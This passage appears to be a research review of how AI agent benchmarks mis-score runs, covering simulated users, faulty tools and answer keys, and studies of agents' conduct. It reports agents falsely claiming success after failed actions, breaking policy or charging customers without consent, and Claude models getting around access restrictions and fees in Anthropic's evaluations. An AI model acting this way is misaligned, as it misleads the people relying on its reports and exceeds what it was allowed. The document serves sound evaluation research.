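Zhou and colleagues tried to make a GPT-5 mini simulator act more like a person by prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But with this prompt the simulator expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

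Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found a similar problem using 483 of the human conversations from that project. They gave simulators detailed personas and compared the resulting success rates with the human rate of 61%. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and no persona, the simulated rate differed from the human rate by 21 points. PPol personas scored highest on a measure of natural behaviour but increased the error to 34 points. The researchers' own method reduced it to 12. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the simulator without a persona was within 9 points of the human rate, and their method did no better.

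Changing a simulator can also improve its calibration for one group and worsen it for another. When Seshadri and colleagues limited the simulator's politeness, its calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Benchmark designers should therefore check a new simulator against people's results as well as their conversational style.

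### What simulated users are good for

Simulated users are cheaper than people. At the prices Jain and Sandhu report, Gemma 31B can play the customer in all 375 tasks for less than $7, not counting the cost of the agent. Seshadri and colleagues expected people to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, so one pass through 375 tasks would take people about 60 hours. The difference is larger in training, where a single round can involve tens of thousands of conversations.

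Simulated users also make experiments easier to repeat. Every agent can face the same customer model with the same instructions, and Shim and colleagues could change one behaviour while holding the task constant, which would be very hard with people. But this depends on the model staying available. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of the models in the original τ-bench paper, but Anthropic had already withdrawn it, a problem that an open-weight simulator avoids.

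The most important claim for simulators is that they can rank agents correctly even if the scores are too high or too low. Shim and colleagues' results give this some support, since their five agents ranked in the same order with every type of customer on both τ-bench and MultiWOZ. But those agents differed widely in ability, and all the customers were simulated.

Rankings from real people are available mainly for other kinds of work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine agents that help users make things such as apps and designs. The best simulator came from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025). Its ranking of the agents had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the ranking based on real users' reactions. If there were no ties, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents. τ²-bench's simulator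 agreed less closely with real users. One simulated user in the study called a logo and banner package "perfect" both when the agent had made the images and when it had supplied only prompts for making them.

Simulators may also favour agents built on the same model. *EIBench* (2026) tests how well models respond to emotions. Rankings from its two simulators correlated with a human ranking at 0.82 and 0.70, but each simulator gave the model it was built on a higher score than the other simulator did.

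On τ-bench, the human studies by Seshadri and colleagues and by Zhou, Sun and colleagues each tested only one agent with people, so they can't show whether people would rank several agents in the same order as simulated users do. Kantharuban and Mueller say this still needs testing. A large lead with the same simulated customer is reasonable evidence that one agent is better than another, but a lead of two or three points is not. Neither lead shows what percentage of real customers an agent would serve successfully.

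Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people attempt a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Researchers would report whether the agents' ranking stayed the same, which would test the ranking claim directly without repeating every task with people.

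## Audits of the tools, tasks and graders

Errors in a benchmark can come from its code and answer keys as well as from the simulated customer. A tool may report a payment that it never recorded, the answer key may give the wrong amount, or the grader may accept two payments where there should be one. Rerunning the agent doesn't reveal these faults, because they are the same in every run. Researchers have found them by reading the code, testing the tools directly and checking individual grades by hand.

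### Tools that don't match their documentation

AppWorld's and τ-bench's graders check the data that tools leave behind, so they rely on the tools doing what their documentation says. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this assumption for 34 state-changing tools in four benchmarks. It confirmed seven tool defects and a flaw in one benchmark's grader.

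For each tool, the researchers turned the documentation into a "contract", a list of clauses that a program can test. A clause may state what must be true before a call, what the call should change, or what it should leave alone. The program starts a fresh copy of the benchmark, saves the environment state, calls the tool and saves the state again. It tries some calls that meet the documented conditions and some that don't. It also varies one argument at a time, because changing an argument that is supposed to matter should change the data the call leaves behind. When a clause fails, a person reads the source code before counting the failure as a defect.

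One of the defects is in τ²-bench's telecom domain. The tool `refuel_data` adds mobile data to a customer's line and bills the customer for it. According to its documentation, the line's status "must be Active", so the contract requires the tool to return an error and change nothing if the line has any other status. The program found a customer with a suspended line and requested 40 GB for it. The tool added the data, created a draft bill for $80 and reported success. The source code contains a check of the line's status, but the check is commented out, so Python skips it.

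The table shows all seven tool defects. AgentDojo tests whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in their data, and MM-ToolSandbox tests tool use with images.

| Benchmark | Tools checked | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | 3 | Reports that it has updated a medical record but saves nothing |
| τ²-bench | 19 | Adds data to a suspended line; doesn't release the seats on a cancelled flight booking |
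| AgentDojo | 7 | Can't turn off a recurring payment; loses the end time of a car rental; doesn't email a Slack invitation |
| MM-ToolSandbox | 5 | Ignores the requested sort order in Venmo |

Simulated apps have to simplify, so not every missing feature is a defect. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept a simplification if the agent can learn about it from the tool's documentation or replies. τ²-bench's cancellation tool fails this test because it records "Seats release not implemented!!!" in a log that the agent never sees.

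The audit is better at confirming defects than at ruling them out. When the researchers inserted 51 faults into real tools, their program detected 11. For most of the 40 it missed, the contract had a suitable clause, but none of the test calls exposed the fault. The program also flagged two of five harmless cases that the researchers had built to resemble defects. It didn't discover any of the original eight problems. People found seven by reading the code, and a simple scan of the code found the other.

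The program did find a new defect when the researchers extended the audit to the rest of AgentDojo. According to a calendar tool's documentation, a cancelled event no longer appears in the calendar, but it still shows up in listings and searches. In total, at least five of AgentDojo's 25 state-changing tools don't match their documentation. This rate can't be applied to the other benchmarks, partly because the researchers already knew of defects in two of them when they chose what to audit.

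### When a faulty tool affects the score

The refuel defect affects a τ²-bench run only if the agent tries to refuel a line that isn't active. Of the 2,285 generated telecom tasks, 1,135 check data that the refuel tool can change. The reference solutions for 1,120 tasks use the tool, always on an active line.

To test refueling on a suspended line, Bellibatlu and colleagues edited those 1,120 reference solutions to suspend the line just before the refuel and resume it afterwards. All 1,120 runs passed with the original tool, but all failed after the researchers restored the missing check, because the tool then refused the refuel. The defect can therefore turn a failure into a pass. The result doesn't show how many tasks the defect affects in practice, because the researchers created one such run for every suitable task and didn't measure how often real agents try to refuel a suspended line.

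The seat defect is even less likely to change a result. τ²-bench creates the expected airline database by running the reference solution through the same tools the agent uses. If the agent and the reference solution both cancel a booking, the seats remain unavailable in both databases and the comparison still succeeds. To expose the defect, the researchers needed a reference solution that books and then cancels the same flight, but none does. They added these steps to six tasks, but the extra booking made every run fail whether or not the tool released the seats.

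Inspect Evals describes a similar defect in the banking domain. The tool for reporting a wrong interest payment doesn't save the report, because the original database has no table for it. Inspect Evals added the table and says that scoring is unaffected, since the same code builds both the expected and the actual database. The shared code does keep the defect from failing an agent that files the report. But in the original version, an agent that never files it also ends up with a matching database, and passes unless the task separately checks for the call.

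### Medical records that never change

MedAgentBench tests agents on a simulated electronic health record. Agents send one kind of request to read patient data and another to submit changes, such as a new order. The benchmark carries out the read requests but doesn't change the record. When an agent submits a change, the benchmark only checks that the request is in a valid format, then replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully".

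The grader then relies on that reply. It searches the transcript for requests that the benchmark reported as accepted and checks whether they contain the right information. Half of the 300 tasks require a change, and none of their graders read the record afterwards to confirm it. For 90 of these tasks, the grader uses the stored data to check whether a change was necessary, but it still grades the change itself from the request.

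The MedAgentBench paper discloses this design, including that its checks concern the content of the request. The 12 models in the paper scored between 0% and 71.33% on the tasks that require a change. These scores are reasonable evidence of whether a model can write a correct medical request, but not of whether it can update a record and confirm the result. The design may even penalise an agent that tries to do so, because a careful agent that reads the record back will find no change and could reasonably conclude that the update failed.

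Bellibatlu and colleagues object that the agent is told something false. Rewording the message to make clear that the benchmark had only checked the request would remove the contradiction without requiring a working medical database. The grader would also need a small change, since it searches for the current wording.

### Wrong answers in τ-bench

Faults in the answer key have affected scores much more clearly. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and shop task in τ-bench and estimated that errors limited even a perfect agent to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. They list corrected reference solutions for 24 of the 50 airline tasks and 18 of the 115 shop tasks. The shop tasks may have fewer errors because Yao and colleagues did repeated trial runs on them.

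In one shop task, the customer wants to exchange an item for the cheapest version. The reference solution exchanges it for the same item, which the shop's policy forbids, so an agent that follows the policy and picks the cheapest version will fail. In one airline task, a customer complains about a delay but doesn't want to change or cancel the flight. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the reference solution issues a $150 certificate.

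Another 31 airline tasks and 53 shop tasks had defensible answers, but their instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the account has two, and only one leads to the expected database. The simulated customer can't tell the agent which card to use if its own instructions don't specify one.

Some of the corrections in *SABER* probably make no difference to scores. Several only let independent actions, such as cancelling two orders, happen in either sequence. Another removes an unnecessary calculation. τ-bench compares final databases, so it should already accept these variations.

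At least one correction is debatable. In one airline task, the customer says someone has already approved a cancellation by phone. The original solution looks up the booking and leaves it unchanged, while the corrected one cancels it. An agent that doesn't accept the unproven claim would pass the original task and fail the corrected one. Many people would consider that caution sensible, particularly if the policy wouldn't otherwise allow the cancellation.

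### Scores after the corrections

Cuadron and colleagues tested three models on the original tasks and on their corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. The table gives the average success rate over three runs, in percent.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
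| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

All the scores rose, but by different amounts. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 gained 33.6 points and moved from last place to first, while Qwen3 gained only 9.2. Variation between runs alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. On the shop tasks, Sonnet 4 moved ahead of GPT-5, but its lead of 0.9 points is too small to mean much.

These results don't isolate the effect of errors in the answer key, because the researchers also rewrote many of the customers' instructions. A clearer instruction can make a task easier as well as fairer. GPT-5 may have gained so much because it already followed the policy where the answer key contradicted it, or because it made especially good use of the added details.

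Removing the faulty tasks avoids this problem. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Princeton researchers excluded the 24 airline tasks that Cuadron and colleagues had identified as faulty and kept the other 26 unchanged. They ran models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task, and every model's accuracy was higher on the smaller set. Scores on Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* pages range from 21.3% to 58.8% for all 50 tasks and from 32.1% to 83.1% for the remaining 26.

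The best agent on the 26 good tasks passed at most 32.5% of its attempts at the 24 excluded tasks, assuming that both pages use the same runs. It scored 83.1% on the good tasks, or 108 of 130 attempts. No agent scored above 58.8% overall, so it passed at most 147 of the 250 attempts at all 50 tasks, which leaves at most 39 passes in 120 attempts at the excluded tasks. Some of the excluded tasks may also be harder, but most of the gap probably comes from their faults.

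However, removing tasks makes each remaining one count for more. With 26 tasks, one task is worth 3.8 percentage points, so small differences between agents mean even less than they did with 50.

Faulty tasks also distort measures other than accuracy. The Princeton researchers asked agents after each task how confident they were, and the agents' confidence matched their results better once the faulty tasks were removed. An agent that solves a task and says so will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency between runs didn't reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that fails an impossible task every time is perfectly consistent.

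### The fixes in τ³-bench

Sierra incorporated corrections into τ³-bench in March 2026, 21 months after the original τ-bench. EvalScope's *tau3 bench* counts more than 75 fixes in the airline, shop and banking domains. According to the project's documentation, *tau2 bench*, the fixes removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected impossible constraints and added instructions for customers whose first choice isn't available. The fixes draw on the analysis in *SABER*, and Sierra credits contributions from other users, including Anthropic.

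If each fix was to a different task, the fixes affected more than a quarter of the 261 tasks outside the telecom domain. The share may be lower, because some tasks may have needed several fixes.

Sierra's announcement doesn't compare agents' scores before and after the fixes. *SABER*'s results suggest that the airline scores could have changed substantially, but they come from a different set of corrections. τ²-bench had kept the original airline and shop tasks, so scores from either older version aren't directly comparable with τ³-bench scores. An agent could appear to improve between versions even if its behaviour hadn't changed.

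### Passing without doing anything

A grader can pass an agent for the wrong reason even when the answer key is correct. As Bellibatlu and colleagues note, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommended practices for benchmark designers, reports that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. This can happen on tasks where the expected database is the same as the original one.

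The airline corrections in *SABER* show how such tasks can arise and why correcting the answers isn't enough. In four of the corrected tasks, the agent should have cancelled, changed or booked a flight, but the original reference solution changed nothing, so an agent could pass by doing nothing until the answer was corrected. In another four, including the one with the $150 certificate, the original solution made a change it shouldn't have. The corrected solution only looks things up or does nothing, so the expected database now matches the starting one and an agent can pass by doing nothing.

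Those four new answers may well be right, since refusing compensation is sometimes the correct response. But the grader also needs evidence that the agent dealt with the customer, such as a required statement in its reply or a check that it looked up the booking. Benchmark designers can easily find the tasks that need a stronger check by running an agent that always sends an empty message and seeing which tasks it passes.

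### Failing a correct run

Graders can also reject work that meets the request. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agents in these benchmarks use websites and desktop software rather than calling named operations as in AppWorld.

The researchers concluded that faults in the benchmark caused 23 of the failures, or 15.3%. In 16 cases, the agent had completed the task but the grader rejected its result. In the other seven, the task itself or something in the environment made success impossible. Another five cases were unclear.

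| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Correct work rejected | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader marked the answer wrong. An AssistantBench agent got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors, from another. One OSWorld task required the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery data.

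The WorkArena results are the most relevant to AppWorld because WorkArena's graders also check stored records. The review found no WorkArena runs wrongly marked as failures, but with only 24 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 14%. This is therefore only mild evidence that checks on structured data make fewer mistakes of this kind.

Deciding which verdicts were wrong was difficult. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On those 104 runs, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one group of people. Reviewers also need good records. When the researchers removed the screenshots, one model found 8 correct but rejected runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

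Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their audit can't show how many passes were wrong. If an agent scored 60% and 15.3% of its failures should have been passes, correcting them would raise its score to about 66%. If some of its passes were also wrong, the corrected score could be below 66%, or even below 60%.

The share of failures caused by the benchmark rather than the agent can also rise as agents improve. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, they account for a tenth of the failures of an agent that scores 50%, but half of the failures of one that scores 90%. Checking failures by hand is therefore most useful when scores are close to the top, and there are also fewer failures to check.

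### What is known about AppWorld

The contract audit didn't cover AppWorld. The closest it came was MM-ToolSandbox, whose grading code is in AppWorld's software package. The researchers couldn't obtain that package, so they couldn't check whether the ignored Venmo sort order affected any scores.

AppWorld's solution programs give it some protection against the faults in the other benchmarks, since a program should fail during development if its task depends on something missing, like the battery in OSWorld. But a solution program makes only the calls its task needs, so it wouldn't reveal a tool that accepts a call it should reject, just as τ²-bench's reference solutions never exposed the missing check on suspended lines. AppWorld's separate unit tests could catch such a defect if they include invalid calls.

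The published scores also show that few AppWorld test tasks are impossible to pass. IBM's HCL-GP system failed three test-normal tasks and seven test-challenge tasks, so at most 1.8% of either set can be impossible. By comparison, *SABER* estimates that roughly 30% of the original τ-bench airline tasks are impossible. Some AppWorld instructions could still be ambiguous, because HCL-GP may have happened to interpret them as intended.

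High scores can't rule out graders that are too lenient. Abrich found that AppWorld's checks for the work-dinner task accept a run that sends the same payment request twice. A lenient check like this can raise the reported score of any agent that makes the mistake it misses, whereas the loading and server problems reported for *ProST* and CANOPY mainly affect training.

### Errors that change rankings

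Impossible tasks lower every agent's score by the same proportion, which keeps the agents in the same order but narrows the gaps between their scores. If 30% of tasks are impossible, agents that would score 90% and 80% on the rest will score 63% and 56% overall. The gap shrinks from ten points to seven, so it takes more runs to tell the agents apart.

A wrong answer that some agents can match is more damaging. The airline task with the $150 certificate fails an agent that follows the policy and passes one that gives compensation too readily. If an answer key has several such errors, a less careful agent can outscore a better one. Lenient graders have a similar effect, because a check that misses duplicate payment requests helps only the agents that send them. The order of the three models on τ-bench's airline tasks changed after the corrections. However, GPT-5 had been only six points behind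 the leader, and the rewritten instructions may have contributed to the change.

Faulty tasks can also mislead researchers comparing two versions of the same agent. *SABER* mainly tested a safeguard that reminds the agent of the rules and asks the customer to confirm before each change to the data. On the original airline tasks, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score by 17.3 points, from 45.3% to 62.6%. On the corrected tasks, it added only 3.1 points, from 78.9% to 82.0%. For Qwen3, the gain grew from 14.0 points to 19.7. A developer who used only the original tasks would have concluded that the safeguard helped GPT-5 more than Qwen3, but the corrected tasks suggest the opposite.

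Some ranking errors come from outside the benchmark. In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed all of one scaffold's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the scaffold's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test set. This would have made the comparison with other agents unfair even if the tools, tasks and graders were all sound.

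## Studies of how agents reach a pass or a fail

Even an error-free grader gives the same verdict to very different runs. An agent may fail and admit it, or fail and tell the customer that everything is done. It may also pass while breaking rules. To find out how often these things happen, researchers have reviewed agents' transcripts, tool calls and status reports.

### One refund with four outcomes

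Suppose a customer named Tom asks an online shop's agent to return a $60 kettle and refund his credit card. The shop's policy allows the return, but the agent must list the details and get a clear "yes" before processing it. The expected database contains one return with a $60 refund.

| Outcome | What the agent does | What it tells Tom | Return in the database | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound pass | Lists the details, gets a "yes" and processes the return | The refund is on its way | Yes | Pass |
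| Corrupt success | Processes the return without asking | The refund is on its way | Yes | Pass |
| Honest failure | Enters the wrong item number and gets an error | The return didn't go through | No | Fail |
| False success | Enters the wrong item number and gets an error | The refund is on its way | No | Fail |

The score doesn't distinguish a sound pass from a corrupt success, or an honest failure from a false success. The two outcomes in each pair leave identical databases, so even a stricter comparison of the data wouldn't separate them.

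The differences matter to Tom, though. After an honest failure he can try again or phone the shop, but after a false success he may wait weeks for money that isn't coming. The corrupt success did him no harm this time, because the agent did what he wanted. If it had picked the wrong item, he would have had no chance to stop it, because it skipped the confirmation.

### Failures reported as successes

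*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs from the public τ²-bench leaderboard, of which 1,730 had failed. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The study sorted failed runs by searching each agent's last message for two sets of phrases. Phrases in the first set, such as "successfully" or "has been", indicate that the agent claimed to have completed the task. Phrases in the second, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human", indicate that it admitted failure or handed the customer over. A failed run counts as a false success if only phrases from the first set appear, as an honest failure if only phrases from the second appear, and as ambiguous otherwise.

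| Domain | Failed runs | False success (%) | Honest failure (%) | Ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45 | 38 | 17 |
| Shop | 895 | 47 | 28 | 24 |
| Telecom | 442 | 3 | 79 | 18 |

On the shop tasks, about 420 runs ended in a false success and 3,134 passed. Even if the agents announced success in every passing run, about 12% of their success messages would have been wrong.

False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, 30% to 35% for the two Claude models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model produced long passages of reasoning before its false claims, but these mostly gave reasons why the action should have worked, without any check of whether it had.

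The phrase search is crude, but a manual check of 200 runs agreed with it 91.5% of the time. An agent that refunds the wrong card and says the refund "has been processed" is accurately reporting what it did without detecting its mistake, which is different from announcing a refund after an error message. A few of these agents may also have truthfully reported a correct result, because of the faulty answer keys in the airline and shop tasks.

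Research on coding agents suggests that many false reports exaggerate real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found 235 claims that overstated a task's success. In 110 of them, the agent presented the work as complete when a requirement was unfinished. In another 56, the agent inferred from a partial result or a limited check that something worked. One agent, for example, relied on a 19-millisecond plugin test that used a stand-in for the real client.

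#### Why the telecom figure may be low

Unlike the shop and airline customers, the telecom customer can check the agent's claims on a simulated phone. If the agent says "your data is working again" and it isn't, the customer may say so, and the agent then has to keep trying or admit that it can't fix the problem.

This explanation is plausible, but the data can't establish it. τ²-bench has only one domain of this kind, the 3% represents just 15 runs, and phone repairs differ from refunds in many other ways. The phrase search could also miss an agent's claim that a phone now works, because many of its phrases are about refunds, bookings and cancellations. Such misses probably don't explain the whole difference, since the share would be only 21% even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, unless the search also mislabelled many honest failures.

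A direct test would give the shop's customers a tool for checking their own orders and leave everything else the same. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) cites the telecom result to argue more generally that software should work out whether a task is complete from its own records where it can, and treat the agent's report only as a clue.

### Status reports in AppWorld

False successes are easier to identify in AppWorld because the agent ends a run by reporting "success" or "fail". Advani used the published outputs of early AppWorld experiments, which contain 8,190 runs by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder in four scaffolds. Advani selected 1,879 failed runs, and the agent had reported success in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

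This figure depends heavily on which runs were counted. Two of the scaffolds, including ReAct, never reported failure in 2,602 completed runs. Advani left them out because a status that is always "success" can't show how the agent assessed its own work. The study also excluded runs that stopped without a status, including 1,042 from the two remaining scaffolds. If all of these runs failed, false successes make up about 49% of all failures in those two scaffolds. The models date from 2024, so neither percentage describes current agents.

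The same counts show that agents in the two remaining scaffolds reported success 2,014 times but were right only 589 times, or 29%. Much of this low accuracy reflects how often the agents failed, since an agent that always reports success is wrong whenever it fails.

An agent that reports "success" may not believe it has completed the task. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which studies agents that act in simulated physical spaces, points out that an agent that wrongly reports success may have misjudged the situation or may just use the report as its default way to end a run. The report looks the same in both cases. AppWorld agents also have to report completion to finish, so the same doubt applies to them.

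False success was most common on the easiest AppWorld tasks, where it made up 88.2% of the selected failures, compared with 70.1% on the hardest. It also varied by app, from 65.2% for Amazon to 94.5% for Spotify. Advani suggests that failure is harder to overlook on Amazon, where the agent has to place an order or make a payment. On easy tasks, the agents that falsely reported success had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure, which suggests that many of the agents reporting false success stopped too early.

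More recent agents still make false reports, at least in robotics. *CodeActionBench* (2026) had agents write code to control a robot and then state whether they had succeeded. The three agents it compares wrongly claimed success in 3 of 20 (15.0%), 13 of 38 (34.2%) and 11 of 41 (26.8%) failed attempts. With so few attempts, the differences between the agents are uncertain.

### Model judges and false success

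A company that runs an agent usually has no answer key, so it might use another language model to read each transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models in this role, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found them little better than guessing. The best judge would rate a false success from τ²-bench as more doubtful than a real pass about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving judges the full task specification didn't improve this result.

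The agent's confident last message seems to contribute to the judges' errors. Four of the five judges did better when the researcher removed it, though mostly only slightly. Faulty answer keys may also have made the judges look worse than they were, because a judge that correctly approves a run is marked wrong if the benchmark mistakenly failed it.

A simple statistical classifier trained on the words in the transcripts did much better, ranking the pair correctly about 83% of the time on tasks it hadn't seen. If a company checked the 10% of runs that the classifier scored as most suspicious, it would catch 72% of the false successes, and about half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. However, the classifier has to learn each domain's vocabulary. When it was trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse, its accuracy on such pairs fell to about 67%.

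The study also reports that judges do no better than chance on AppWorld, but that test has a flaw. Judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and were scored on how well their answers separated false successes from honest failures. Both groups had failed, so a perfect judge would always answer "no" and also score no better than chance. The classifier's accuracy of about 95% on AppWorld has a related limitation, because the classifier separates agents that reported success from agents that reported failure, which the status already shows.

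### Passes that break the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked at the other half of the problem, the runs that pass. They tested GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 four times on each of τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. GPT-5 also served as the judge. It received the policy, the task's expected result and the full transcript, and checked six criteria:

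- **Policy compliance:** the agent's actions follow the policy.
- **Policy faithfulness:** the agent describes the policy correctly.
- **Execution consistency:** the agent's account of its actions matches what it did.
- **Data faithfulness:** the prices, dates and other details it gives match the tools' replies.
- **Intent adherence:** the agent respects the customer's stated wishes.
- **Question fulfilment:** it answers every direct question or explains why it can't.

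The first four criteria concern procedure, and the last two concern how well the agent served the customer. A run that passes but fails any of the six is called a corrupt success. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed under the ordinary score and under a stricter score that also requires meeting all six criteria.

| Model | Shop, ordinary | Shop, strict | Airline, ordinary | Airline, strict |
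|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61 | 27 | 48 | 30 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68 | 16 | 40 | 9 |

In both domains, about 27% of GPT-5's passes were corrupt. For Mistral, the share was 76% on the shop tasks and 78% on the airline tasks. The stricter score changed the ranking on the shop tasks, where Mistral went from seven points ahead of Kimi to 11 points behind. GPT-5 stayed first in both domains, and the airline ranking didn't change.

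Reliability fell even further. GPT-5 passed all four attempts at 58% of the shop tasks under the ordinary score, but only 24% under the strict one. No model exceeded 24% under the strict score in either domain.

#### What the agents did wrong

Some of the violations would cause real trouble. In one airline run, Kimi changed a customer's flights correctly but told him that an 11 p.m. flight would leave at 5 p.m. When the first payment method failed, it also switched to a different one without asking. In another run, Mistral charged $209 to a customer who had agreed to $69.

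In one run, a customer falsely told GPT-5 that she was a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but still called her a Gold member in its note when it transferred her to a human colleague. The run passed because the agent had looked up the profile and changed nothing in the database. But the colleague might have relied on the note and given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

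Other violations are minor. Kimi told one customer that basic economy tickets can't be changed, but didn't mention that the policy allows an upgrade to another cabin. This omission breaks the same rule as inventing a policy, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their strict score treats all violations alike. The 27% to 78% range therefore measures how often a violation occurred, but is a poor measure of how much harm it would do.

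The simulated customer caused a few of the cases. In one, a customer with a family emergency couldn't cancel or change her ticket, so GPT-5 found her a new flight. She agreed to the booking, but the model playing her ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to book it. The judge faulted the agent for not booking the flight. The task's expected database contained no new booking, so the agent would have failed if it had booked the flight.

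#### How far to trust the judge

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge, GPT-5, had marked as corrupt and agreed with it on 94% to 95% of them for each model. GPT-5 did much better than the judges in Advani's study, but it had a different task. It had to point to a specific violation in a run that it could compare with the policy and the expected result.

The manual review also checked only the runs that the judge had flagged, so it can't show how many violations the judge missed. This could skew the comparison between models because GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as its competitors'. If it overlooks the kinds of mistake it tends to make, its own share of corrupt successes is too low. A second judge from another company could test this with little extra work.

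### Passes without the needed evidence

An agent can follow every rule and reach the right result without solving the task as intended, because it came across the answer somewhere. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) uses the term "success provenance" for whether an agent's success depended on information that the benchmark's designers intended it to have. Finding a leaked answer in a transcript doesn't settle this, since the agent might have succeeded without it.

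The AcquaBench audit runs the same question under three conditions. In the first, the agent has only the intended sources. In the second, one source has an added sentence that gives the correct answer. In the third, the same sentence gives a wrong answer of a similar type and length. If the extra text only changes how the agent searches, scores in the last two conditions should be similar. If the agent relies on the planted answer, it should score much higher when that answer is correct.

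The researchers used 135 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Agents could look up the sources in four ways, such as a search tool or a stored memory, which gave 540 attempts per model in each condition. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Intended sources only | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 70.9 | 45.0 |
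| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0 | 83.9 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0 | 83.3 | 64.3 |

Agents scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher when researchers planted the correct answer than when they planted the wrong one, so the agents clearly relied on the planted answer. The correct answer raised scores by 11 to 18 points, and the wrong answer lowered them by 7 to 8.

A leak can also hide a difference between models. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by five points with only the intended sources, but they scored about the same when the correct answer was added.

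Such leaks can be hard to spot in a transcript. In a further test with 36 questions, the researchers split the answer between two sources so that neither was enough alone. The correct version still led the wrong one by 11.8 points for Llama and 14.6 for the larger Qwen model. One detector had worked well in the first test by searching for a single source that matched both the question and the agent's answer, but it no longer picked out the affected runs.

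These results seem to conflict with the experiment in which AppWorld agents almost never called a command that offered the full solution. The results probably differ because of where the answer appeared. The AppWorld agents would have had to choose an unfamiliar command from a list, while AcquaBench put the answer in material that the agents were already searching. Agents may therefore ignore an obvious shortcut but still pick up a leaked answer during an ordinary search.

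AcquaBench used small, fairly old models and didn't test AppWorld or τ-bench, so the effect may be much larger or smaller there, but the method would transfer. Researchers could put a file in the supervisor's file system that appears to come from an earlier run and lists what each roommate owes for a bill. One version would have the correct amounts and another the wrong ones. If the agent's payment requests followed the file, a pass wouldn't show that the agent could work out the shares itself.

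Agents sometimes produce the right answer without looking anything up. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) took tasks from public datasets and removed tools needed to complete them. Agents still gave some correct outputs. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand, and in 91 the agent had answered without calling any of the required tools. They suggest that the models may have seen the tasks or answers in their training data, although a model could also know or guess some answers.

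AppWorld is better protected against this than a set of general questions, because a model can't know how much Nora owes Priya unless it has seen that task before. τ-bench is more exposed, since an agent may pass some tasks that call for a refusal without opening the booking.

### Workarounds outside the simulation

On real systems, the route an agent takes can affect other people even when its goal is harmless. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. They exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. In a different kind of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when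 it shouldn't have. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the company cut off web access in all its internal tests in response. A grader that checked only whether an agent had obtained the right data would pass both an agent that used a permitted source and one that bypassed the fee.
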